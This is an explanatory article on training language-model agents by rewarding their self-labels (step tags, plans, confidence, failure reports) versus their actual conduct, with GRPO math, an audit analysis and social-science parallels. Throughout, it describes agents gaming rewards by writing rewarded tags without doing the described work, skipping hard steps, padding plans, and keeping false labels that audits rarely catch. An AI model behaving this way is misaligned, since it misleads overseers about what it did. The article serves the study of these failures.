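# Rewarding what a model says it is doing versus rewarding what it does

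## Self-labels and the ways training can score them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its attempts. Each attempt receives a number, called the reward, and the program becomes more likely to make the kinds of attempts that scored well. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, usually reward results, such as a correct answer to a math problem or a finished task in a simulated environment.

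Some developers also reward statements that a model makes about its own work. An agent may tag a step "exploring", set out a plan before it starts, put a number on its confidence, or list the instructions it failed to follow. A *label* is a statement of this sort in a form that training can score. The model's *conduct* is what it does, as an observer could establish from its actions, outputs and their effects without relying on its own description. A *label reward* depends at least partly on the label, while a *conduct reward* depends on actions or results, regardless of the label.

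Label rewards are meant to improve labels in the hope that conduct will improve too, or that bad conduct will at least be easier to see. The risk is that labels and conduct undergo *decoupling*, where labels become worse at predicting or influencing conduct, or the model uses rewarded labels more often without doing more of what they describe.

### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Together, these probabilities define the model's *policy*, which is how likely it is to produce each possible output in each situation. Training changes the policy in a loop. The model samples several outputs for one prompt, a scoring program gives each output a numerical reward, and an update adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring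 ones less. The update uses only these rewards, which contain no information about why an output scored well.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a text version of household chores in which an agent reads a description of a room and types commands such as "go to", "open", "take" and "clean". As a running example, suppose an agent must put a clean mug on the countertop, and the mug is in one of six closed cabinets. The agent writes a tag before every command, and "explore" is the tag for looking somewhere it has not yet looked in this attempt. The tag is a label, while opening a cabinet for the first time is conduct, which can be checked in the log of commands.

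Much of the work on label rewards uses an algorithm by the name of GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO grades on a curve. It compares each output only with the other outputs for the same prompt, and turns the reward r of output i into an *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

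If the agent attempts the mug task four times and succeeds only on the first, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the successful attempt and lowers that of the other three. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from a fixed reference copy of the model. Groups are larger in practice; Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question.

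In the basic version, every token of an output receives the same advantage. If the winning attempt contained a pointless second look into cabinet 1, that command becomes more likely, and so does the tag before it. Shao and colleagues also describe a version that scores each reasoning step separately and credits its reward to the tokens in that step and in earlier steps. This assigns credit more narrowly, but the tag and the command within a step still become more or less likely together.

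### Four kinds of label

A *step tag* names the type of step that the agent is taking. In the household game it might look like this:

> Tag: explore. Command: open cabinet 3.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RLVMR*, train agents that tag their steps as planning, exploration or reflection.

A *declared plan* or *declared mode* covers the whole task or a stretch of it:

> Mode: sequential. Plan: find a mug, wash it in the sink, put it on the countertop.

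In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models choose among four planning modes. A predefined plan is fixed at the start, a sequential one changes after each step, a hierarchical one splits the task into subgoals, and a search tries several candidate plans and keeps the best result.

A *stated confidence* is a number for how likely the model's answer or result is to be right:

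> The mug is clean and on the countertop. Confidence: 0.9.

A stated confidence is useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that results given a confidence of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) presents RLCR, a method that trains models on this kind of number.

Last, a *self-report of failures* lists where the work fell short:

> The task asked for a clean mug. I put the mug on the countertop without washing it, so I did not follow that part.

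The reports in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) are of this kind, and the reward for a report does not affect the reward for the main answer.

The timing of these labels matters more than their wording. A plan and the step tag in the household game are *advance labels*, which the model writes before the action they describe. Because a language model generates each token based on all the text before it, an advance label can steer the action that follows. A confidence score or a list of failures is an *after-the-fact label*, which the model writes once the action is over. It can inform a reader or a later step, but it cannot change the action it describes. Rewarding it can change future actions only by updating the weights that produce both labels and actions.

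A model that writes a label before acting may already have chosen its action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid of walls, a key and a locked door. They cut its reasoning off at many points, forced a choice among the four possible moves, and noted when the favored move stopped changing. In 99.87% of the 753 decisions where the reasoning explicitly announced a move, the forced choice had settled before the announcement, typically by about 500 tokens. The reasoning still affected the choice. When the researchers transplanted a stretch of reasoning from one decision into another, the forced move followed the transplanted text. A tag such as "explore" may likewise come after the choice if the agent writes it at the end of a long deliberation.

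### Why developers score labels at all

Rewards based on results are sparse. ALFWorld counts a task as a success only when the agent has carried out the full instruction, so an agent that finds the mug, washes it and drops it on the wrong surface gets the same reward as one that never opens a cabinet. Under GRPO, if all attempts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of such a tie as p^G + (1 − p)^G for an agent that succeeds with probability p in each of G attempts. If the agent succeeds one time in twenty, a group of eight attempts ends in a tie about 66% of the time, and a group of sixteen about 44% of the time.

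Ties also become common late in training, when a model has come to do the same thing every time. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate phone screens and found that the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% at the start of training to 48% later.

Labels are also easy to detect. A few lines of code can find the word "explore" in front of a command. Checking conduct takes more work. To test whether an agent had carried out its plan, Oota and colleagues had to remove the parts of the plan that named no action, then match the remaining steps to commands using rules specific to each benchmark. Building the tasks and their success checks can take even more work. Liu and colleagues cite five months of human effort to create the data for AppWorld, a simulated world of phone apps.

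Under GRPO, a label reward has the most influence when every attempt at a task has the same outcome, and even a small one can then have a large effect. Suppose all four attempts at the mug task fail, but two contain an "explore" tag worth 0.2. The rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the tagged attempts get advantages of +1 and the others −1. A bonus of 0.02 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. The tag counts for less when outcomes differ. If one untagged attempt earns 1 for success, one failed attempt earns 0.2 for its tag and the other two earn nothing, the tagged attempt still gets an advantage of about −0.24.

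Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found a related weakness in GRPO when several rewards are added together. In a group of two attempts where one earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. Some later variants of GRPO drop the division by the standard deviation, which would shrink the tie-breaking advantages in the mug example to ±0.1. That does not fully solve the problem, because when one objective was much easier than the others, models often pursued it whatever weights the designers had set, and writing "explore" is easier than finding a mug.

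### Four ways to score a label

"Rewarding labels" can mean different things, depending on what the scorer compares the label with. The last column of the table shows what can still earn the full label reward if the scorer makes only that comparison.

| Way of scoring | What the scorer checks | In the household game | What can still earn the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence and form | Whether the label is there and has the right format | A program finds a permitted tag before each command | "Explore" in front of any command at all |
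| Content, as read by a judge | Whether the wording meets a standard | A second model grades the agent's stated reason for exploring | A persuasive reason that the next command ignores |
| Agreement with the model's own action | Whether label and action match | A program checks that the command after "explore" opens an unsearched place | Needless searching under a correct tag |
| Agreement with an outcome | Whether a later result bears the label out | A program compares a confidence of 0.9 with success or failure in the game | An accurate forecast of failure |

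The least demanding way to score a self-label is to check only that it is present and correctly formatted, and sometimes that is all a developer wants. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave a model one reward for correct answers and another, equally weighted, for putting its reasoning between designated markers. The markers are a minimal label ("this part is reasoning"), and DeepSeek-AI deliberately designed the format reward not to constrain the content of the reasoning.

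A *judge* is a model or program that scores outputs. When the score depends on content, the judge is usually a second language model. It can assess things that no simple rule captures, but the model being trained can learn to exploit it. DeepSeek-AI kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because it had seen them lead to reward hacking at scale, where a model finds ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted.

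Scoring a label by whether it matches the model's own action ties the label to something outside its text. Hu and colleagues combined a reward for the correct action with a rule-based score for whether the action matched the intent in the model's reasoning. They gave vague reasoning a neutral score so that empty phrases would not count as consistent. But a vague statement then scores higher than a specific one that the action contradicts, so vagueness is safer for a model that often departs from its stated intent. A model can also reach agreement either by correcting the label or by changing the action.

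When training scores a label by whether it matches an outcome, the model has a harder time earning reward with words alone, because the outcome is separate from the label and often outside the model's control. This scoring also requires someone to know the outcome, so it loses some of the savings in effort that made labels attractive.

### Three ways a label reward can fail

The label may be false, as when the agent writes "explore" and then opens cabinet 1, which it searched two steps ago. Comparing the labels with the command log exposes this, and a reward for labels that match the actions would penalize it.

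A label may also be true and yet have no influence on the action. Suppose the agent writes "explore" and opens cabinet 3 for the first time, but would have opened it after any other tag, or after none. The log can't reveal this. Detecting it requires an intervention that replaces the tag, leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and checks whether the next command changes. Such a tag still has some use to an observer as a description, but rewarding it gives no direct control over what the agent does. A model's actions can also conflict with its true statements. Okcu and colleagues illustrate this with three failures in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose that direction anyway. They obtained these reports through separate queries, so the cases show that the model could produce the right information, not that it wrote a warning just before the move and then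 ignored it.

In the remaining failure, the model changes its action to suit a label that is easy to earn. This is easy to mistake for success because the label is true. Suppose every correct "explore" tag earns a bonus, and the agent is at the sink holding the mug. The useful next command is to wash it, but washing doesn't count as exploring. Training can then favor an agent that opens cabinet 5 instead and correctly tags the action "explore". Liu and colleagues faced a version of this risk in *Explorer-Zero*, where one model invents tasks for another and earns a bonus for each subtask it declares along the way. They withheld the bonus from redundant subtasks, then checked whether the rest were padding. Confidence scores allow the same distortion. Damani and colleagues point out that under one common scoring rule, a model can do best by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero.

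Neither checking the command log nor swapping the tag would flag the agent at cabinet 5, because its tag matches its action and may well influence it. The loss shows only when the agent is compared with one that had the same training without the bonus. That comparison has to use a measure that does not depend on the label, such as the number of mugs that end up clean and on the countertop.

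## When paying for labels selects the same behavior as paying for conduct

A label reward and a conduct reward favor the same behavior if the label guarantees the conduct. If the household agent could never write "explore" without then looking somewhere new, rewarding the word would work as well as rewarding the search. There is no such guarantee with language models, because the policy links a label to the next action only through probabilities, which training can also change. Whether a label reward changes them depends mostly on whether the label comes before or after the action.

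### Labels written before the action

Let l be a label and a the action that follows it. The probability that the model produces both is

π(l, a) = π(l) × π(a | l)

Here π(l) is the probability of writing label l in the current situation, and π(a | l) is the probability of taking action a once l is in the text. Training moves the weights along the *gradient*, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest, which has the symbol ∇. For any probability π, calculus gives ∇π = π ∇log π. Applied to the product above, with R for the reward and E for an average over the model's own outputs, this splits the gradient into two parts:

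∇(expected reward) = E[R ∇log π(l)] + E[R ∇log π(a | l)]

The left part changes how often the model writes each label, and the right part changes what it does after each label. Now let R be a label reward g(l), which depends on the label alone. For any given label, the right part becomes

g(l) × Σ_a π(a | l) ∇log π(a | l) = g(l) × Σ_a ∇π(a | l) = g(l) × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so when the weights change, the changes in those probabilities cancel out. A reward for a label given before an action therefore puts no pressure, on average, on the choice of that action. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy optimization chapter of its Spinning Up course, derives this identity as the "expected grad-log-prob lemma". A companion proof in OpenAI's *Extra Material* applies it to any reward that an agent earns before it acts.

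Suppose the agent is searching a house for the mug. After writing "explore", it enters a new room 70% of the time, and a single adjustable number controls this percentage. Each time the agent earns the bonus for the tag, the update raises that number by 0.3 units if the agent then enters a new room and lowers it by 0.7 units if the agent stays in a room it knows. Over a hundred steps, seventy increases of 0.3 and thirty decreases of 0.7 cancel exactly.

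GRPO keeps the average push on the action at zero when each attempt has one label followed by one action and all the reward comes from labels, because the advantages then depend only on which labels the group contains. The model's actions can still change somewhat, because the pushes rarely cancel exactly in a small batch. OpenAI points out that terms like these add noise to the update.

Some details of GRPO also prevent the cancellation. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the standard version divides each output's contribution by its length. After a highly rewarded label, a short action is therefore reinforced more strongly per token than a long one, so the label reward can teach the model to take shorter actions. Clipping can also interfere, but only after the first update on a batch. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that clipping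 leaves the gradient unchanged while the old and new probabilities are equal, as they are before that update.

Experiments with random rewards suggest that these details can matter. By the argument above, a reward that ignores the output should have no effect on average. Yet *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews a report that Qwen-Math models made large gains on a set of math problems after training on random rewards. Several other model families showed no gains of that size. One explanation is that the training reinforced solutions the models had memorized, and another is that clipping biased the training.

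A label reward can also weaken a conduct reward when training adds the two together. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that as groups grow, GRPO follows the plain gradient divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Suppose the agent finishes its task one time in twenty, for a reward of 1, so the standard deviation is about 0.22. If half of the attempts also earn 1 for a tag that is unrelated to success, the standard deviation rises to about 0.55, and the pressure toward actions that finish the task falls to 40% of what it was.

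### From 55% to 70%, or to zero

Even if a label reward has no direct effect on the action after each label, overall conduct can still change, because the model may write different labels. It may also change because labels and actions depend on the same weights. Leave the shared weights aside for now, and suppose that the agent writes "explore" before half of its steps. It enters a new room 70% of the time after that tag and 40% of the time after any other. Overall, it enters a new room in

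0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

of its steps. Rewarding the tag moves its share from one half toward one, and the rate of new rooms rises to 70%. It goes no further, however large the bonus and however long the training. A reward for entering new rooms would instead raise the 70% and the 40% themselves, and could take both to 100%.

The benefit of the label reward equals the increase in the tag's use times the gap between the two percentages, here 0.5 × 30 = 15 points. With no gap, the reward would only increase the tag's use. If new rooms were rarer after "explore" than after other tags, rewarding the tag would reduce exploration.

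The tag also has to cause the gap. If the agent's choice is settled before it writes the tag, as Okcu and colleagues usually found with announced moves, the 70% may reflect the earlier reasoning, and the same tag after different reasoning would not have this effect. Rewarding the tag also gives credit to the reasoning that precedes it. Training could then favor either reasoning that leads to exploration or writing "explore" after any reasoning, since both earn the full bonus.

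The result is worse if the conduct is penalized. Suppose the tag earns a reward of 0.2, while entering a new room carries a penalty of 0.05 (perhaps because the developer penalizes long walks) and brings no reward of its own. Writing the tag still increases total reward, since the extra exploration that comes with it reduces reward by only 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 per step. But the penalty depends on the action, so it does not cancel, and training makes the agent enter new rooms less often after every tag. In the long run, the agent writes "explore" before every step and never enters a new room.

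Exploration can increase before training reaches that point. If training adjusts the tag and the two percentages at the same rate, the spread of the tag at first adds more new rooms than the penalty removes. A developer who checked early would see both tags and exploration increasing.

In a real task, exploration often helps the agent find the mug, so a reward for finishing the task also favors exploration. If that reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty for walking, the agent keeps exploring because of the conduct reward rather than the label reward.

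### Labels written after the action

For an after-the-fact label, the policy factors the other way, as π(a) × π(l | a). The label's reward now arrives after the action, and the pressure on the action is

E[G(a) ∇log π(a)]

where G(a) is the average label reward that follows action a. This is zero only if every action leads to the same average label reward. Otherwise training favors the actions that are easiest to label well. OpenAI explains why the earlier cancellation fails with the example of a person who chooses each morning, with even odds, between jogging and going to work early. Before the choice, the odds of a jog are 50-50. Given the later fact that the person went to work early, they are zero. In the same way, a label that comes after an action carries information about which action the model took.

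Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for a clean mug on the countertop and 1 for an accurate report of what it did wrong. If it skips the washing, the failure is obvious, so its report is accurate 95% of the time. If it tries to wash the mug, it succeeds only 10% of the time so far, and what went wrong is harder to tell, so its report is accurate 80% of the time. Skipping earns 0.95 on average, while trying earns 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90. Training therefore favors skipping, even though the reports are usually accurate and the developer didn't intend to reward leaving the mug dirty.

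A developer can remove this direct credit by applying the label's reward only to the label's tokens. The update then contains E[g(l) ∇log π(l | a)] and omits the term that would change π(a). In the example, the agent learns to report its actions accurately, whatever they were, and the 0.10 for clean mugs is the only reward that affects its washing. OpenAI also keeps the two rewards separate when training confessions.

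More precise credit assignment would not remove the incentive to skip the washing. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal credit for a token as the change it makes in the expected final reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes VinePPO, which estimates such expectations by sampling several continuations from a point in the text and averaging their rewards. Under the ideal rule, an action that follows a rewarded label gets exactly zero credit, so the noise disappears. But an action that comes before the label still gets credit for making the label easier, because it really did. Removing the incentive to skip the washing means deliberately ignoring this real effect.

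A long task combines the two cases, because the tag at step five comes before the action at step five but after the actions at steps one to four. A bonus for each "explore" tag therefore favors early actions that leave time for more tags. If each tag earns 0.2 and finishing the task earns 1, ten tagged steps earn 2, and an agent that finds the mug at once misses most of that bonus.

### Rewards for agreement

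If training rewards a match between label and action, the reward depends on both, and neither part of the gradient vanishes. After writing "explore", the model becomes more likely to enter new rooms, as a developer would hope. But it also writes more of the labels that it tends to match. An agent that always explores and labels it correctly can reach 100% agreement, and so can one that never explores and never claims to. In the terms of *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, the scorer compresses many different behaviors into one score, and that score doesn't favor the useful one.

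Rewarding agreement between label and action favors vague labels. Suppose the agent's alternative to "explore" is "continue", a tag that any action satisfies. "Continue" always earns the agreement reward, while "explore" earns it 70% of the time. Training then makes new rooms more likely after "explore", but it also makes "explore" rarer. In a minimal model, where small gradient steps adjust only the share of "explore" tags and their 70% success rate, agreement rises from 85% to 99% while "explore" falls from half of the steps to about 18%. The agent enters a new room 94% of the time after "explore", but its overall rate of new rooms drops from 55% to just under 50%.

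The length of a plan raises the same problem. If the agent carries out each step with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it completes a one-step plan 90% of the time and a three-step plan 0.9³ = 73% of the time. A reward for completing the declared plan therefore favors "find a mug" over "find a mug, wash it, put it on the countertop". To earn as much with the three-step plan, the agent would have to complete each step 96.5% of the time. Even if the longer plan raises the rate of finished tasks by ten percentage points, the shorter plan earns more overall when the reward for completing a plan is more than about 0.58 times the reward for finishing the task.

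This incentive depends on the scoring rule. If the reward is the share of declared steps that the agent completes, the one-step and three-step plans both average 90%, so plan length doesn't affect the reward, although easy steps still score higher than hard ones. If the reward is one unit per completed step, the three-step plan averages 2.7 units and the one-step plan 0.9, so the agent gains by padding its plans.

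### Reward shaping, multitask incentives and cheap talk

Researchers met versions of these problems long before language models, in robotics and in economics. In reinforcement learning, *reward shaping* means adding extra rewards to guide an agent toward a goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gets 100 at the goal. If it also gets 3 points for every move in the right direction, it can keep gaining points by going forward, turning back and going forward again, forever. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which a simulated bicycle drove in circles around its starting point because they had rewarded it for heading toward the goal and not punished it for heading away.

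Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

for each move, where γ is the discount that the task applies to later rewards. With this form, any policy that is best with the extra rewards is also best without them. Ng and colleagues also proved that the form is necessary if the designer knows nothing more about the task, because any other extra reward could make the best policy a bad one in some task. In tasks without discounting, Klassen adds the conditions that every attempt eventually ends and that the end state has a potential of zero.

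A label bonus can take this form if the state includes the text so far. Let the potential be 0.2 while the agent's latest tag is "explore", and zero otherwise. Without discounting, the agent gains 0.2 when it switches to that tag and loses 0.2 when it switches to another tag or the attempt ends. The bonus therefore sums to zero over every attempt, however many times the agent writes "explore". Basic GRPO uses only each attempt's total reward and subtracts the group's average, so this safe bonus has no effect on it. The bonus could still speed up learning in a version that credits each step separately. To affect basic GRPO, a label reward has to give some attempts a higher total than others, and then the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy for the task stays the same.

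*Defining and characterising reward hacking* reports the broader negative result that no non-trivial proxy is "unhackable". A proxy is a reward that stands in for the true objective, as a label reward does. The post acknowledges that the result relies on a strong definition, under which a policy change that raises the proxy must never lower the true reward, and a developer may need a much weaker guarantee.

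In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied how to pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. In one model, a contractor divides attention between something the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time, and something the homeowner can't, such as care over details. They proved that the best contract of the form "fixed sum plus bonus" has no bonus, because any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to attend only to finishing on time, and the job would then be worth nothing to the homeowner.

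The proof requires that the unmeasured part is essential, that attention to one part comes entirely at the expense of the other, and that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. If accurate labels are the measured part and good conduct is the unmeasured part, the last condition often holds for a language model, since it can already do many tasks before this kind of training starts. It is less clear that attention to labels comes entirely at the expense of conduct. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the bonus should be larger when effort on one part makes the other easier. In their example of teachers whose pay depends on tests of basic skills, the case for bonuses rests on whether teaching those skills helps or displaces the teaching of higher-order thinking. A similar question is whether writing a plan helps an agent act well or uses up its effort.

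*Cheap talk* is communication in which lying carries no penalty and the listener can't verify what the speaker says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The receiver's action affects both of them. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the number. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in one of the proofs and confirmed the theorem.

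For example, suppose the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the number, while the sender wants an action 0.1 higher. The most informative message the sender can credibly send is whether the number is above or below 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 after hearing "below" and 0.65 after hearing "above". A sender who knows the number is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the sender wanted an action at least 0.25 higher, no message would carry any information.

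According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is a stable outcome (though not the only one) when speaker and listener have common interests, and talk is worthless when their interests are directly opposed. A reward g(l) given for a label regardless of whether it is true itself creates a gap between the model's interests and the reader's, because the same label earns the most in every situation. The model writes that label each time, so a reader learns nothing from it.

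These results assume that the receiver knows the sender's incentives and responds to them. A person reading an agent's reports might do so, but a fixed scoring program doesn't. The results also assume that a message has an effect only through the receiver, but a label written before an action can steer the model's choice of action. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out, cheap talk is one end of a range that runs to fully verifiable claims. Developers can move toward the verifiable end by checking some of the labels.

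### Random audits

Suppose a false label earns b more than a true one, and the developer checks a random fraction p of the labels and subtracts a penalty F from the reward for each false one. The model gains nothing on average from false labels if

p × F ≥ b

With b = 1 and audits of 5% of labels, the penalty has to be at least 20. If the audits make mistakes, it has to be larger. An audit that catches 80% of false labels and wrongly flags 5% of true ones is only 75 percentage points more likely to flag a false label than a true one, so the minimum penalty rises to 1 / (0.05 × 0.75), or about 27.

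This condition concerns average rewards, and GRPO changes the averages. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when a group contains only two different rewards, the size of each advantage depends only on how many attempts got each reward. If all eight attempts in a group have false labels and one fails an audit, that attempt gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the others get about +0.38, whether the penalty is 20 or 2,000.

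In a group with four true and four false labels and a 5% audit rate, there is an 81% chance that no audit hits a false label, and each false label then gets an advantage of +1. In most other cases, one false label takes the penalty of 20, but dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the loss to an advantage of about −2.6. Averaged over all such groups, a false label has an advantage of about +0.75, so training strongly favors it even though its average reward is no higher than a true label's. To stop training from favoring false labels in these groups, the developer would have to audit about a quarter of the labels, even with an unlimited penalty.

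*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found a related bias in models that predict random outcomes. Dividing by the standard deviation pushed them toward overconfidence, and without the division their predictions were calibrated. Removing the division also restores the audit condition in the example above, because the average advantage of a false label is then exactly zero. Very large groups would help too, since nearly all of them would contain a few failed audits.

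### Shared weights

All of these calculations treat the probability of a label and the probability of an action as separate numbers. In a language model, the same weights produce both, so an update that makes "explore" more likely also changes what the model does after writing it. For a small update of size η, the change in log π(a | l) is approximately

η × ∇log π(a | l) · E[g(l′) ∇log π(l′)]

where l′ ranges over the labels the model might write. The dot product measures how far the weight changes that favor the rewarded labels also favor action a. When labels and actions have separate weights, it is zero, and the example stops at 70% as calculated.

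When the label and the conduct share weights, rewarding the label can make the conduct more or less likely. Training might strengthen internal features that underlie both the word "explore" and the search for new places, and the agent would then enter new rooms more than 70% of the time after the tag. Or the model might start using the tag where there is nothing to explore, which could weaken the tag's link to exploring and lower the rate toward 40%. Restricting the reward to the label's tokens doesn't prevent these effects, because those tokens also depend on the shared weights. It is therefore unclear whether training a model only to report its failures would make it fail less often or more often.

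No general theorem gives the sign or size of this effect for a real model. Both depend on what the model learned earlier, the range of tasks in training and how long training lasts. An experimenter can measure the effect by inserting the same "explore" tag into the same situations before and after training. If, before training, the agent enters a new room 70% of the time after this tag and 40% of the time after other tags, the tag has a 30-point lead. If the 70% drops to 50% after training, the lead over the original 40% has shrunk to 10 points, even if the agent now writes the tag at every step.

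## What survey research found when people's statements were checked against their behavior

Social scientists have compared people's statements with their behavior since the 1930s. A stated attitude or intention resembles an advance label because it comes before the behavior researchers want to predict, while a survey answer such as "yes, I voted" resembles an after-the-fact label. Both kinds of statement are often wrong, for partly different reasons.

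### LaPiere's hotels and Wicker's review

In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Asians was common in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the country with a Chinese couple. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to these places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

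LaPiere's 1934 study has clear weaknesses. The person who answered the letter may never have met the couple, and about half of the places didn't reply. LaPiere, who was white, accompanied the couple on many of the visits, and it is harder to turn away two courteous people at the desk than to refuse a whole group by mail. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later readers mistook his point. LaPiere thought of an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and warned that questionnaires measure it badly.

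*Attitudes versus Actions* (Wicker, 1969) reviewed studies that had measured both attitudes and behavior, and found that the correlations between them were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. At a correlation of 0.30, one measure accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. Wicker concluded that attitudes were more likely to be "unrelated or only slightly related to overt behaviors" than closely related to them (quoted in Frymier and Nadler, 2017, *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*).

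An experiment from this period by Lawrence Linn had the opposite result from LaPiere's, in which hotels had treated people better than their letters suggested. As Kruglanski recounts, Linn asked white women, hypothetically, whether they would pose with a Black man for a photograph that would circulate widely. He later asked them to agree to such a photograph, apparently for a real integration program. Many were less willing in practice than they had said. The two answers differed for 59% of the women, and the discrepancy was largest among those who had expressed the most positive attitudes.

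### A statement predicts best when it names the act

The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein offered an explanation for many of these weak correlations. According to their *compatibility principle*, a statement predicts behavior best when both refer to the same action, target, context and time. In his letter, LaPiere asked about a whole ethnic group without specifying a time, while the clerks had dealt with one couple on one evening.

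Davidson and Jaccard (1979) tested the principle by asking women about contraception and recording whether they used the pill over the next two years. Attitudes toward birth control in general correlated at only 0.08 with pill use. The correlation was 0.32 for attitudes toward the pill, 0.53 for attitudes toward using it, and 0.57 for attitudes toward using it during the next two years. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, a later review by Ajzen and Fishbein, reports that general attitudes correlate well with patterns of behavior but not with specific acts. For example, a person's attitude toward religion may poorly predict whether they will be in church next Sunday but better predict their religious life over a year.

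Ajzen's *Theory of Planned Behavior* builds on this principle by treating the intention to perform a specific act as the most direct psychological cause of that act. It holds that the intention depends on the person's attitude toward the act, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have over it. Perceived control can also affect whether they carry out the intention. Hagger's *Moderation Effects in the Theory of Planned Behavior*, a pooled analysis of health studies, found that intentions predicted behavior better when perceived control was high, though the effect varied widely for reasons the analysis could not identify.

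Intentions predict behavior better than attitudes do. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports average correlations with later behavior of 0.30 for attitudes, across 426 studies, and 0.42 for intentions, across 465. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites an earlier synthesis of 422 studies that found a correlation of 0.53 for intentions, which still accounts for only 28% of the variation in behavior. Some of the correlation may reflect people who intend to keep doing what they already do. When researchers control for past behavior, the figure for intentions falls to 0.22.

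Most of the gap between intention and behavior comes from people who intend to act and don't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". Some of them forget. In one experiment they describe, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. Others change their minds. In one study, intentions correlated with behavior at 0.60 for people whose intentions were stable over time and at 0.27 for people whose intentions were unstable.

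Habit can also weaken the link between intentions and behavior. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, concluded that well-practiced behavior in a constant setting becomes automatic, so its past frequency directly predicts its future frequency. Conscious intentions matter more when the behavior is new or the setting is unstable or difficult. According to Sheeran and Webb, experience with a behavior at first makes intentions more stable and more predictive, but after a certain point the behavior becomes automatic and intentions predict it less well.

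### Changing what people intend

These correlations don't show that changing people's intentions would change their behavior. People who intend to exercise may already be fitter, richer or less busy. In a 1964 article, Festinger distinguished whether attitudes relate to behavior from whether changing an attitude changes behavior. He found only three studies on the second question, and none clearly showed that it does.

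Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group. In each experiment, the treatment significantly strengthened people's intentions, and researchers then measured their behavior. The difference between the two groups' average scores was 0.66 standard deviations for intentions and 0.36 for behavior.

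If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person ranked above about 75% of the comparison group in strength of intention, but above only about 64% in how much they did the behavior. A public health agency that looked only at intentions and expected behavior to change as much would overestimate that change by more than 80%.

Conner and Norman describe three similar reviews, in which the gap varied in size:

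| What the treatments changed | Tests or studies | Change in the statement (d) | Change in behavior (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions, many behaviors (Webb and Sheeran) | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Intentions to be physically active | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Intentions to be active or eat healthily | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Attitudes toward health behaviors | 87 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Some of the change in behavior probably did not come from the change in intentions. Webb and Sheeran also found 15 studies in which the treatment barely affected intentions (d = 0.07), yet behavior still changed by 0.20. The main group of studies had 0.59 more change in intentions than these 15, but only 0.16 more change in behavior. This comparison is crude because the two groups of studies used different treatments. Still, a treatment can also give people skills, confidence or reminders, which may change what they do without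 changing what they say they will do.

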